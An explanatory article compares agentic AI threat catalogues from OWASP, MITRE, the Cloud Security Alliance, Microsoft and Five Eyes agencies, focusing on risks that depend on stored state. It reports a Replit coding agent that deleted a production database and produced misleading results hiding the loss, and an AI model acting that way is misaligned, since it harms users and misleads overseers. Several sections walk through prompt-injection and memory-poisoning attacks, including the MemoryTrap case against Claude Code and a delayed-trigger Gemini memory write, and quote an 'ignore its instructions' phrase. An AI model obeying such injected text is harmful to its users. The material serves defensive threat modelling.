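# Agentic AI threat catalogues and how they classify state-dependent risks

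## What is a threat catalogue for AI agents, and when does a risk depend on stored state?

A threat catalogue for AI agents is a published list or taxonomy of the ways agents can fail or attackers can subvert them, usually with recommended controls. An agent here is software in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and acts towards a goal with little human intervention, such as a program that reads a company's mailbox each morning, works out which invoices are due and pays them. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Industry groups, software companies and national cyber agencies all publish threat catalogues.

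Some of the risks in these catalogues arise because an agent carries information forward from one step to the next, and often from one day to the next. Someone who tampers with that information on Monday can do harm on Friday through a request that looks ordinary, and a control that examines only Friday's request can't detect the attack. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, which introduces a test set of attacks spread over many sessions, Azarafrooz (2026) opens by claiming without qualification that agent guardrails (the filters and rules around a model) are memoryless. That may or may not be true of the controls that the catalogues recommend. Checking requires a definition of state and a way to tell whether a given control uses it.

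### Where an agent keeps its state

State is everything an agent carries from one step to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, lists the parts of a typical agent as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. State can build up in or around nearly all of them.

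The first kind of state is the context window, the text that the model reads at each step, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Much of this text disappears when a session (one continuous run of conversation or work) ends, but some can carry over into later sessions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes the examples of a chat thread that continues over several sessions and an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can change how the agent later answers everyone else.

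Long-term memory is designed to outlast a session. The agent, or the software around it, saves facts and preferences and loads them in later sessions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a taxonomy from a software-security community, distinguishes this from short-term memory, which is limited to a single session. A retrieval store is similar but holds documents, which the agent need not have written. Software searches the store for passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

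An agent also holds a goal, a plan for reaching it, and settings that govern both. Some of this is stored in configuration files. MITRE lists tampering with these files as a separate attack technique, since a changed file remains after any single agent is gone and affects every agent that shares it. Credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and permissions that let an agent act on other systems, are often kept in the same files for convenience. A cached permission is also state. If software decides at start-up that an agent may open customer accounts and stores that decision, the agent carries the decision forward.

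The last form of stored state is shared files and messages, which are easy to overlook because they are not usually called memory. Azarafrooz's examples are a database row that a tool call changes, a file in shared storage, a scheduler's queue and an environment variable that the next agent reads. In one scenario from the paper, a secret enters a system as a configuration value. A later session summarises it as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and a session after that sends it out of the company as an attachment to a status update. Nothing along the way marks the text as coming from a protected source. The system lacks provenance, a record of where a stored item came from and who wrote it.

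### What a catalogue is for

Catalogues serve threat modelling, in which a team examines a system from an attacker's point of view, ideally before building it. OWASP breaks the exercise into four questions: what system the team is building, how it could fail or come under attack, which defences to put in place, and whether the work was thorough enough. A catalogue helps the team answer the second and third. OWASP's contributors think that older methods for conventional software need extending for AI, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, likewise argue that traditional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use up-to-date taxonomies when they plan a deployment, and name OWASP's and MITRE's.

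The publications come in different forms, which affect what a reader can learn from them. In a ranked list, such as the Top 10 for agentic applications that OWASP (2025) launched in December 2025, the publisher selects only a few risks. A taxonomy is meant to cover a field by dividing it into classes and placing each threat in one. An attack-technique matrix has a column for each of the adversary's aims, such as gaining a foothold or keeping it, and lists the techniques that serve each aim below it. MITRE also grades its techniques by maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Government guidance is mostly advice for organisations on whether and how to deploy an agent. The guidance that CISA (2026), the United States cyber-defence agency, announced on 1 May includes advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

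These differences make the catalogues hard to compare directly. A fault that spreads without an attacker fits poorly into a matrix of attackers' actions. OWASP's taxonomy pairs each threat with its own controls. The Directorate and its partners arrange most of their advice by stage of development, so readers there have to work out which control addresses which risk.

### Four risks and a common way in

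Memory poisoning means placing false or malicious content in what an agent stores and will later rely on. In OWASP's example, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory registers chartered flights as free. From then on, the attacker can book these flights without passing payment validation, using requests that may look ordinary.

Delegation abuse is the misuse of authority that a user or agent has passed to another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of the agent's access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The audit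 logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a party with high privileges that acts on behalf of someone who has none.

Goal manipulation means changing what an agent is trying to achieve, either all at once or in small steps. In the slow version, which OWASP calls gradual plan injection, the attacker adds subtle sub-goals to the agent's planning, so that the agent drifts from its original objective while its reasoning still looks logical.

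A cascading failure is a fault in one component that spreads to others and grows. It does not require an attacker. In OWASP's example, one agent in an automated financial workflow misreads an anomalous transaction as legitimate, and the agents after it validate that reading and act on it. Every message in the chain is well formed and comes from a source that the next agent is set up to trust.

Attackers commonly compromise agents through prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. This works because agents do not keep data and instructions apart. For example, a model asked to summarise an email may carry out a command in it. The Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden prompt causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

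Injected text can depend on stored state because it need not act at once. MITRE describes adversaries who leave prompts in emails, shared documents or service-desk tickets, where the text can remain for a long time before an agent reads it, and can then affect many users. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an adversary can also simply prompt the model to add an instruction or preference to its memory. A single injection may therefore corrupt what an agent stores, change its goal or misuse its permissions, and the agent's output may then affect other agents. However, a stolen credential can lead to delegation abuse without any injected text, and many cascades could start from an honest mistake.

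A risk depends on state when its harm depends on earlier steps or stored data, so the current request alone may look harmless. State dependence is a property of the particular case more than of the catalogue category. For example, goal manipulation includes a message that tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and email out the customer list, which is obviously harmful on its own. The category also includes gradual plan injection, where the last step may look harmless.

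### Sorting controls by what they can use

Controls can be sorted the same way. The scale below is only for comparing catalogues and appears in none of them, and a publisher might well disagree with where it places one of their own controls. A "request" is whatever is asked for in a single step, whether through a user's message, a tool call or a message from another agent. In the notation below, rₙ is the request being judged, r₁ is the first request in the session, and f is a fixed rule that turns its inputs into a verdict such as allow, block or flag.

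| Kind of control | What it computes | What the verdict can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless check | f(rₙ) | The current request and fixed rules |
| Session check | f(r₁, …, rₙ) | All requests so far in this session, which the control discards when the session ends |
| History check | f(rₙ, H) | The current request and a record H kept across sessions or agents |
| Continuity check | Does S = W? | The stored state S now in use, and a protected record W of the last authorised write |
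| State-limiting control | No verdict | Nothing; it cuts down what the agent stores, or for how long |

History checks and continuity checks both need a record, but they detect different problems. OWASP recommends a history check that flags an agent whose memory changes unusually often, but an attacker who makes a single edit would not trigger it. A continuity check would catch that edit because S would no longer equal W. However, it would miss the false rule behind the travel agent's free flights if the agent wrote that rule to its own memory and had the authority to do so. A digital signature on each stored item is slightly weaker than a continuity check. It shows only that an authorised party wrote the item at some time, so last month's signed version would still pass if an attacker restored it.

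State-limiting controls can reduce harm without anyone detecting an attack, since they work without inspecting anything. Session isolation stops an agent from carrying what one user told it into another user's session, retention limits delete old memories, and short-lived credentials expire. OWASP recommends all three. If the travel agent lost its pricing notes every night, the attacker would have to start again every morning, but the agent would also lose whatever was useful in the notes.

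A control is stateless if its verdict depends only on the current request and fixed rules. If the verdict also depends on earlier requests from the same session, the control needs that session's history. If anything beyond those requests could change the verdict, the control draws on a longer record.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prompt-injection filters that look for malicious instructions. A filter that scans each incoming message by itself is stateless, because it returns the same verdict whatever came before. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of past attacks, but that training is part of its fixed rules and holds no record of this agent. If the operator instead gives the filter the whole context window, deleting earlier turns could change the verdict. The filter is then a session check, though its product name may be the same. Recommendations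 to "filter inputs" often don't specify whether the filter should see earlier turns.

A rate limit depends on stored state. If the limit is ten requests per minute, the eleventh is blocked only because the earlier ten were counted. OWASP recommends restricting high-frequency task requests per agent session, which is a session check. A daily cap on an agent's payments, counted across sessions, would be a history check. Both controls store only a number, with no record of what the requests contained. A limit on volume would therefore do little to detect the injections Azarafrooz describes, which arrive one innocuous fragment at a time over more than fifty sessions. The scale sorts controls by what their verdicts can depend on, not by quality.

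An expiring token is harder to classify because it fits two categories. When a token carries its own expiry time, the service compares that time with the clock without consulting earlier requests, so the check is stateless. The expiry is also a state-limiting control, because it ends authority that someone granted earlier. If the service also looks the token up in a list of revoked tokens, that lookup is a history check, because its result depends on a stored record. The Directorate and its partners go further and ask for credentials that expire when the job is complete, which requires some part of the system to keep track of the job.

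Stateless checks are still useful, because many harmful requests are recognizable as harmful on their own. The Directorate's guidance includes an example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. A rule about who may delete logs, applied to that one request, would have stopped the deletion, and checking earlier history would have added little.

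A defender's stored state can itself be a weak point. In another of the Directorate's examples, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets relies on permission decisions cached at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can call sensitive account functions because it reuses the cached permission instead of checking each call. The remedy is to check permissions on every request. An attacker can also corrupt the record that a history check relies on. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker gradually alters the memory of an AI security system until it classes malicious activity as normal. A filter that stores nothing between requests is not exposed to this kind of attack.

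## Who publishes the catalogues, and how does each one sort its threats?

How a publisher sorts its threats affects how easily a reader can find the ones that depend on stored state. A catalogue sorted by component will probably have a heading for memory. One sorted by attackers' aims or organisational mistakes may split an attack on memory across several headings, so a team that reads only the sections that seem to apply to its product can miss part of it.

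### OWASP's taxonomy

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. Contributors to its GenAI Security Project have written two catalogues of agentic AI threats. They are free to use and not legally binding.

OWASP's older catalogue, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, appeared in February 2025 with fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16, on attacks against the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and T17, on compromised components from suppliers. OWASP called the revision minor and said it synchronised the taxonomy with the newer Top 10.

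Version 1.1 keeps some outdated text from before the revision. OWASP still says there that it added no new supply-chain threat because its list for language-model applications already covers supply chains, but the table a few pages later lists one, T17. The section on controls announces five playbooks and then gives six. These are small errors, but anyone who cites a threat by number should also give the version.

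The taxonomy covers only threats that are new with agents or take a new form in them. For the rest, OWASP refers readers to its other lists, to MITRE's ATLAS and to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OWASP treats the security of retrieval-augmented generation as a general language-model issue and leaves it to its list for language-model applications. The documents an agent retrieves therefore fall under one OWASP list and its memories under another, even if the software keeps both in the same database. OWASP does not always keep to this division. In one of its tool-misuse scenarios, an attacker poisons the agent's long-term memory by planting content in a vector database (a store searched by similarity of meaning).

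OWASP arranges its seventeen threats by six questions about the system. A team answers the questions in order and, for each yes, examines the threats linked to that question.

| Question | Threats to examine if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out for itself the steps towards its goals? | T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation; T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors; T8 Repudiation & Untraceability |
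| Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? | T1 Memory Poisoning; T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or external integrations? | T2 Tool Misuse; T3 Privilege Compromise; T4 Resource Overload; T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation |
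| Does it need human engagement to work? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T13 Rogue Agents; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

The path includes a separate question about memory, so a team that follows it is unlikely to overlook the topic, but the question's wording could mislead. OWASP's definition of memory includes the steps an agent took earlier in its current run, and T1 explicitly covers short-term memory, so almost every agent relies on memory in this sense. A team whose product has no long-term store might well answer no to a question about "stored memory", and would then skip all the memory attacks, including those on the context window.

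OWASP puts other forms of state under other questions. Under tools, it describes an attacker who persuades an agent to take temporary administrative privileges and then finds a way to keep them. Under authentication, an attacker finds a long-lived access token and uses the agent's identity until someone revokes it. Under multiple agents, an attacker passes a request back and forth between two agents until the system grants it on the assumption that someone has already validated it. In all three cases the harm depends on something the system carried forward, but the agent doesn't need long-term memory.

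OWASP also splits cascades between T5 and T12. It places T5, in which a false statement spreads and grows, under the memory question, though it says such statements also travel through messages between agents. A team with several agents and no stored memory would not reach T5, but it would reach a similar scenario under T12, where an attacker plants false data in the messages.

OWASP's recommended controls are in six playbooks, which closely follow the six questions. Each playbook addresses one or more threats, and only T3 and T16 appear in two playbooks. OWASP labels the steps within a playbook proactive, reactive or detective. These labels describe when a control acts, not what information it uses. For instance, the proactive step against memory poisoning includes both scanning a candidate memory for anomalies, which a stateless check could do, and limiting how long memories last, which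 requires no verdict. Readers therefore have to examine each control to find out whether it uses history.

OWASP also says that memory integrity matters to both its second playbook, on memory, and its fifth, on human oversight, but none of the steps in the fifth mentions memory. This gap is odd because a person who approves an agent's actions often depends on a summary the agent has assembled from its memory.

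### The Top 10 for agentic applications

OWASP's second catalogue is its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after the Agentic Security Initiative, the group that wrote it. The title carries the year 2026, but OWASP published it on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). In its press release, OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year. A review board that included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute then examined the list.

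In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the initiative's leaders, describes the Top 10 as a compass built on OWASP's earlier work, meant to direct attention to a few risks and connect them with real incidents and other standards. The editors chose the entries for their importance, so the entries didn't need to be mutually exclusive, and they overlap. A single incident can easily fit three of them, because Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) describes what an attacker achieves, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) describes where the attack enters, and Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes how the damage spreads.

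*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures and attacks involving agents, gives some idea of how much the Top 10 entries overlap in practice. It applies 964 Top 10 codes to 451 incidents, a little over two each, and 350 of the incidents have more than one code. The counts for each entry therefore can't be added up to get the number of incidents, and a rise in one entry doesn't imply a fall in another. The registry uses the codes as a searchable index of mechanisms, and it warns against reading them as a measure of severity or real-world risk.

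Stored state has one entry of its own, ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. It is broader than T1 because Sotiropoulos includes retrieval stores alongside memory and context windows, whereas the taxonomy refers readers elsewhere for retrieval. State also appears in several of his other entries. He attributes identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) partly to cached credentials and inherited roles, and insecure communication between agents (ASI07) partly to replayed messages. His example of human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) is a finance operator who approves a fraudulent payment because a poisoned memory entry influenced the agent's checks.

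When OWASP launched the list, it presented the ten risks as the experience of early adopters and named an incident for six of them. For ASI06, the incident was an attack on the long-term memory of Gemini, Google's assistant. It named none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Delegation abuse falls mostly under ASI03 and cascading failures under ASI08, so two of the four risks compared here had no named incident in the launch announcement. Sotiropoulos gives an example of each, but both seem hypothetical. In one, a coding assistant's access token leaks to another agent. In the other, a false alarm makes defensive agents shut down a network.

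### Why the codes must not be mixed

The two lists include many of the same threats but number them differently. Sotiropoulos says one goal of the Top 10 is to map to the older taxonomy. The pairs below come from comparing the definitions, and OWASP might pair some threats differently.

| Top 10 entry | Closest threats in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | T2 |
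| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | T3, T9 and the delegation part of T14 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T17 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 and part of T12 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T13 and part of T7 |

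Three threats from the taxonomy have no close counterpart in the Top 10: resource overload (T4), untraceable actions (T8) and flooding human reviewers with requests (T10). All three can contribute to other entries. For example, an overloaded component might set off a cascade, and missing logs make attacks that develop over several days harder to reconstruct.

Memory poisoning is T1 and ASI06, while goal manipulation is T6 and ASI01, so a spreadsheet that drops the prefixes would assign each threat's controls to the other. The mistake is easy to miss because tool misuse is number 2 and privileges are number 3 in both lists, so the first few rows someone checks may look right.

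Even with the right prefix, a code can't be translated mechanically, because OWASP has sorted some incidents differently in the two lists. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database and produced misleading results that hid the loss. The taxonomy lists this case under supply chain attacks, but OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 used it as the example of a rogue agent. Similarly, an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The taxonomy classifies this as a supply chain attack, while the announcement uses it as an example of tool misuse. Both readings of the Amazon case are reasonable, since the malicious text came in through a software update and was meant to make the assistant misuse its tools. But a company that converted its old records with a table like the one above would file both incidents under ASI04 rather than the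 categories OWASP used in the announcement.

The choice of list also changes how good a product looks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, reports that its risk categories cover 8 of the 17 threats in the taxonomy (47 per cent) and 6 of the 10 entries in the Top 10 (60 per cent). A buyer would learn more from which risks the guardrail covers than from either percentage. Of the risks compared here, it covers memory poisoning and goal manipulation under both lists and leaves out cascades (T5 and ASI08).

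Names can also change. In Sotiropoulos's slides, which partly show the release candidate, ASI06 appears both as Memory & Context Injection and under its final name, and ASI01 appears once as Agent Behavior Hijack. Documents written in late 2025 may use these earlier names.

### What the 2026 list for language models changed

OWASP has a third relevant list, the Top 10 for applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition 3 August 2026. The list is relevant because agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, though it does not catalogue threats to agents. The older taxonomy also relies on it for retrieval, supply chains and misinformation. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) said the editors had drawn on thousands of real incidents and extended the mappings to other catalogues, including ATLAS and the Top 10 for agents.

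Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary of the changes by the security vendor Invicti, the entry now includes injected text that persists in memory and the wider damage that an injection can do through an agent. An attack on an agent's memory may therefore qualify for a code in three OWASP lists: LLM01 in the 2026 edition, T1 and ASI06.

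Excessive agency, or giving an application more power to act than its task needs, has moved from sixth place to third. Invicti attributes this to real deployments of agents and calls it the biggest climb on the list, but by its own figures unbounded consumption (the runaway use of computing resources) climbed further, from tenth to sixth. The ranking is based partly on a vote among OWASP's community and partly on incident data, and these sometimes disagree, so a rank is a rough guide to how often something happens. For misinformation, the incident data suggested a much higher place than the vote did.

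OWASP has also expanded System Prompt Leakage, which dealt with an application's standing instructions, into Hidden Context Exposure, which Invicti says applies to any hidden operational context. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the network company Akamai, Meiri (2026) connects the growing prominence of this entry and of excessive agency with the spread of multistep workflows. The entry's scope has grown, but its rank slipped from seventh to eighth. It mainly concerns secrecy, because an attacker who reads an agent's hidden context learns how to attack it. Quietly changing that context belongs under prompt injection or one of the poisoning entries.

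Since the reordering, these codes need the year to identify a threat. In version 1.1 of the taxonomy, OWASP refers readers to LLM08:2025 for attacks on retrieval stores. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* now lists those attacks ninth and Hidden Context Exposure eighth. A reader who looked up LLM08 in the new edition would find advice on keeping context secret instead of advice on false content in a database.

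More codes are likely to follow. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares AI threats with insurance coverage, mentions an OWASP Top 10 for agent skills (packages that extend what an agent can do). That project was at an early stage in April 2026.

### Sorting by layer, by tactic and by kind of failure

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025. MAESTRO is primarily a method for finding threats, with some examples. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team looks for threats within each layer and then for attacks that cross from one layer to another.

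A scheme like this classifies state by the layer of software that holds it. Memory and retrieval stores belong mostly to data operations, a plan to the agent framework, and messages between agents to the ecosystem. This suits engineers, who can assign each layer to the people who run it. It works less well for an attack that changes form as it passes between layers, such as the leaked secret in Azarafrooz's scenario. Each team may find its own layer sound, so the analysis depends on the final step, in which someone looks across the layers.

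MAESTRO comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, but OWASP recommends that practitioners consider it and describes it as an extension of STRIDE, an older method for conventional software. OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO in its own taxonomy because, it said, a formal methodology can put newcomers off, and because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine learning and application threats, which OWASP wanted to leave out. OWASP has also published a guide that applies MAESTRO to multi-agent systems, so *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts the framework among five linked documents in OWASP's agentic series.

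MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, sorts ATLAS by the attacker's aims, which it calls tactics. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, version 5.1.0 (November 2025) had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. MITRE has extended ATLAS since then, so the totals are probably higher now.

MITRE's ATLAS matrix places the poisoning of an agent's context and memory under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. This fits an attacker's reason for targeting memory, since a planted instruction survives the end of the session and acts again without a second intrusion. The poisoned agent's later actions, such as sending out data, belong to a different tactic, so an analyst has to link the techniques together to describe the whole attack. State appears in ATLAS as something an attacker uses, so the matrix has no place for a stored mistake with no attacker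 behind it, though such a mistake could do the same harm.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The taxonomy divides failures into security failures, which involve a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It then splits each category into failures that are new with agents and failures that other AI systems already had but that matter more in agents. It lists memory poisoning as a security failure.

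Microsoft's taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong, so it can include failures that involve no attacker and has more room for accidents than ATLAS. The drawback for stored state is that a single cause can lead to both security and safety failures. If an attacker puts a false dosage rule into a medical assistant's memory, the memory loses its integrity and a patient may be harmed. If a clinician enters the same rule by mistake, the danger to the patient is the same, but the case would probably be treated as a safety failure only. A control that compares new memories with a trusted reference could catch the rule in both cases, but it may never be built if the security and safety teams each leave it to the other.

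### Government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance is not legally binding.

The agencies sort risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They don't number the risks or give a total. The text has fifteen sub-headings, with two under privilege, four under behaviour, six under structure, three under accountability and none under design and configuration. A reported count of 23 risks doesn't match the headings and must depend on how someone divided the paragraphs.

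The agencies give memory no category or sub-heading of its own. They warn that text from "memory bases" can carry injected prompts into the context window, and advise operators to monitor the agent's interactions with memory. Under structure, the sub-heading for data covers the theft of stored information, such as prompts, documents and access keys. Under behaviour, the agencies discuss data poisoning, by which they mean corrupted training data. Neither passage quite fits an attacker who writes a false rule into a deployed agent's memory, because that attacker has stolen nothing and changed no training data.

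The other risks are easier to place. Delegation abuse comes under privilege, where the agencies describe agents that inherit or accumulate more access than they need. They treat cascading failures mainly as a structural risk, which fits because these faults arise from the connections between components. They split goal manipulation between two sub-headings of behaviour, one for agents that misinterpret or over-pursue their goals without interference and one for agents that an attacker has misled. State also matters in design and configuration, which covers cached permissions. The guidance's advice on state is therefore spread across four of its five categories.

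The agencies say that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS focus on weaknesses in the models and so may miss some attacks specific to agents. This criticism is fair to the 2025 OWASP list they name. It is less fair to OWASP's work as a whole, because the Top 10 for agents was already available and is listed among the resources at the end of the agencies' document. It also understates the coverage of ATLAS, which includes techniques that target agents' memory and configuration.

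Other governments have produced documents on agents that are not threat catalogues. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is organised around what a company should do, such as limiting risks before deployment and keeping people accountable for the agent's actions. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month to encourage technical standards for agents. These could eventually matter more than any catalogue, because a supplier can be required to meet a standard. When the joint guidance came out, though, the six agencies still described the relevant standards as immature and counted this among the things that make agents riskier.

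### How the catalogues compare

The catalogues agree about many threats, but their publishers did not reach that agreement independently. OWASP says that its taxonomy draws on work by NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, and that Microsoft's failure modes refer to the taxonomy. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team sat on the review board for the Top 10. Sotiropoulos lists NIST, Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those consulted on it, and the British centre is also one of the six agencies that recommend OWASP's and MITRE's taxonomies. The appearance of memory poisoning in several catalogues is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than if separate groups had each discovered it. The differences between the catalogues are more informative because they show what each publisher thought readers would look for.

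| Catalogue | Sorting principle | Where stored state appears |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 (17 threats) | Six questions about how the system works | A category of its own, and a property of threats under other questions |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications (10 entries) | Importance, as judged by contributors | One entry, ASI06, and a property of several others |
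| OWASP, Top 10 for language-model applications, 2026 (10 entries) | Importance, from a vote and incident data | A property of several entries |
| Cloud Security Alliance, MAESTRO (7 layers) | Layer of the architecture | A property of threats in several layers, mostly data operations |
| MITRE, *ATLAS* 5.1.0 (16 tactics, 84 techniques) | The attacker's immediate aim | A technique under persistence |
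| Microsoft, *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* | Security or safety, and new or existing | One of the security failures, with effects that can also be safety failures |
| Six Five Eyes agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (5 categories) | Source of the risk within the organisation's system | Absent as a category, and a property of risks in four of the five |

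## How do the catalogues treat memory poisoning?

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious content into an agent's stored state. The content stays there after the attacker has gone, and the agent loads it during a later task and acts on it. The catalogues describe broadly the same sequence but differ in which stores they treat as memory.

### From the write to the action

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a Cisco researcher who co-leads the ASI06 entry, describes an attack in which each step can look ordinary. It exploits a vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that Cisco named MemoryTrap. A developer copies a code repository and asks Claude Code for help with it. The agent finds that some software packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The installation carries a malicious payload,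 which reaches the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session). Claude Code also copied user memories into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gives the most weight, so the attacker's text could end up there too. That text could then influence the agent in other projects and after a reboot.

A stateless check would have found little evidence of an attack at most of these steps. When the memory is written, the request is to install some missing packages. At retrieval, the agent reads its own memory file, and at the action step it does whatever the developer asked for that day. The check would have had the best chance of detecting the attack at installation, but only if it examined what the package does.

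Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt. A false memory could still enter the store, but it would carry less authority. The fix doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of control, because it produces no verdict and deletes nothing. The Cisco researcher considers it the right fix for the path his team found, and considers MemoryTrap a clear example of ASI06. He helped write that entry, so the close match is not independent evidence that the category is well defined.

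The Gemini attack that OWASP cites for ASI06 delays the write to memory until the user sends a later message. OWASP's announcement gives only the attack's name, but it most likely refers to one that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in February 2025. A user asks Gemini to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Google had limited what Gemini could do with its tools while processing untrusted text, so the instructions tell Gemini to save a false fact about the user to long-term memory if the user later types a common word such as "yes". When the user replies "yes" to something in the summary, Gemini saves the fact. In the demonstration, it recorded that the user was 102 years old. Google rated the risk as low, partly because an attacker first has to trick someone into summarising the document.

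A stateless check on that write would have examined only a one-word message from the legitimate user, but a session check that still had the document could have found the instruction that led to the write.

Other attacks are much cruder. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to poison assistants' memories for marketing. The button's link contains a prompt, so a click can send the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The harm comes later, perhaps when the user asks which product to buy. But the instruction is fairly easy to recognise by itself, so a stateless check on new memories could probably stop many of these attempts.

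### Which stores count as memory

The attacks above can change an agent's later behavior by altering its session context, its long-term memory, memory shared by several agents, or the files that define its identity and settings. The catalogues group these stores differently.

OWASP includes short-term, long-term and shared memory in T1 and gives four scenarios. Two involve slow corruption of one system's memory (the travel agent with the false price and the security system that learns to accept malicious activity). In a third, an attacker writes incorrect refund policies into the shared memory of a customer-service application. Other agents apply and reinforce these policies, and the company loses money and gets into disputes with customers. Isolating users' sessions would not help much here unless the company also stopped using shared memory.

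In the remaining T1 scenario, the attacker splits an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, so the agent never sees the whole sequence and fails to recognise it. The attack works because the agent remembers too little, and it doesn't require anything false to enter memory. Two of the controls that would help the travel agent, session isolation and short retention, could therefore make this attack easier. Defenders would need a record of past requests that persists across sessions. Azarafrooz built the CSTM-Bench test set around attacks like this.

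MITRE separates the stores more carefully. Under its technique AI Agent Context Poisoning, it distinguishes poisoned memory from a poisoned thread, which is a conversation whose earlier messages the model continues to read. MITRE's *Memory* defines memory poisoning as manipulation that persists into future chat sessions, and describes the store as a database specific to one user. Users change this database through normal conversation, so injected text can change it too. The poisoning changes only the database, although MITRE describes the result as a lasting change to the language model. An operator can therefore delete a false memory without retraining the model.

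MITRE ATLAS has other techniques for data stores related to memory. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents worded to match common queries that an attacker places where an agent's tools will fetch them. A separate technique covers changes to configuration files. An analyst who records MemoryTrap in ATLAS would therefore need at least two codes, one for the memory and one for the hooks.

ASI06 is broader. The Cisco researcher includes hooks and local configuration in his discussion of the entry, reasoning that a poisoned settings file can steer every later session just as a poisoned memory can. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, also places "cross-tenant vector bleed" under the entry. In this failure, one customer's stored content appears in another customer's results.

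| Store | OWASP taxonomy 1.1 | OWASP Top 10 for agents | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | T1 | ASI06 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread |
| Long-term memory | T1 | ASI06 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
| Memory shared by several agents | T1 | ASI06 | No separate entry under context poisoning |
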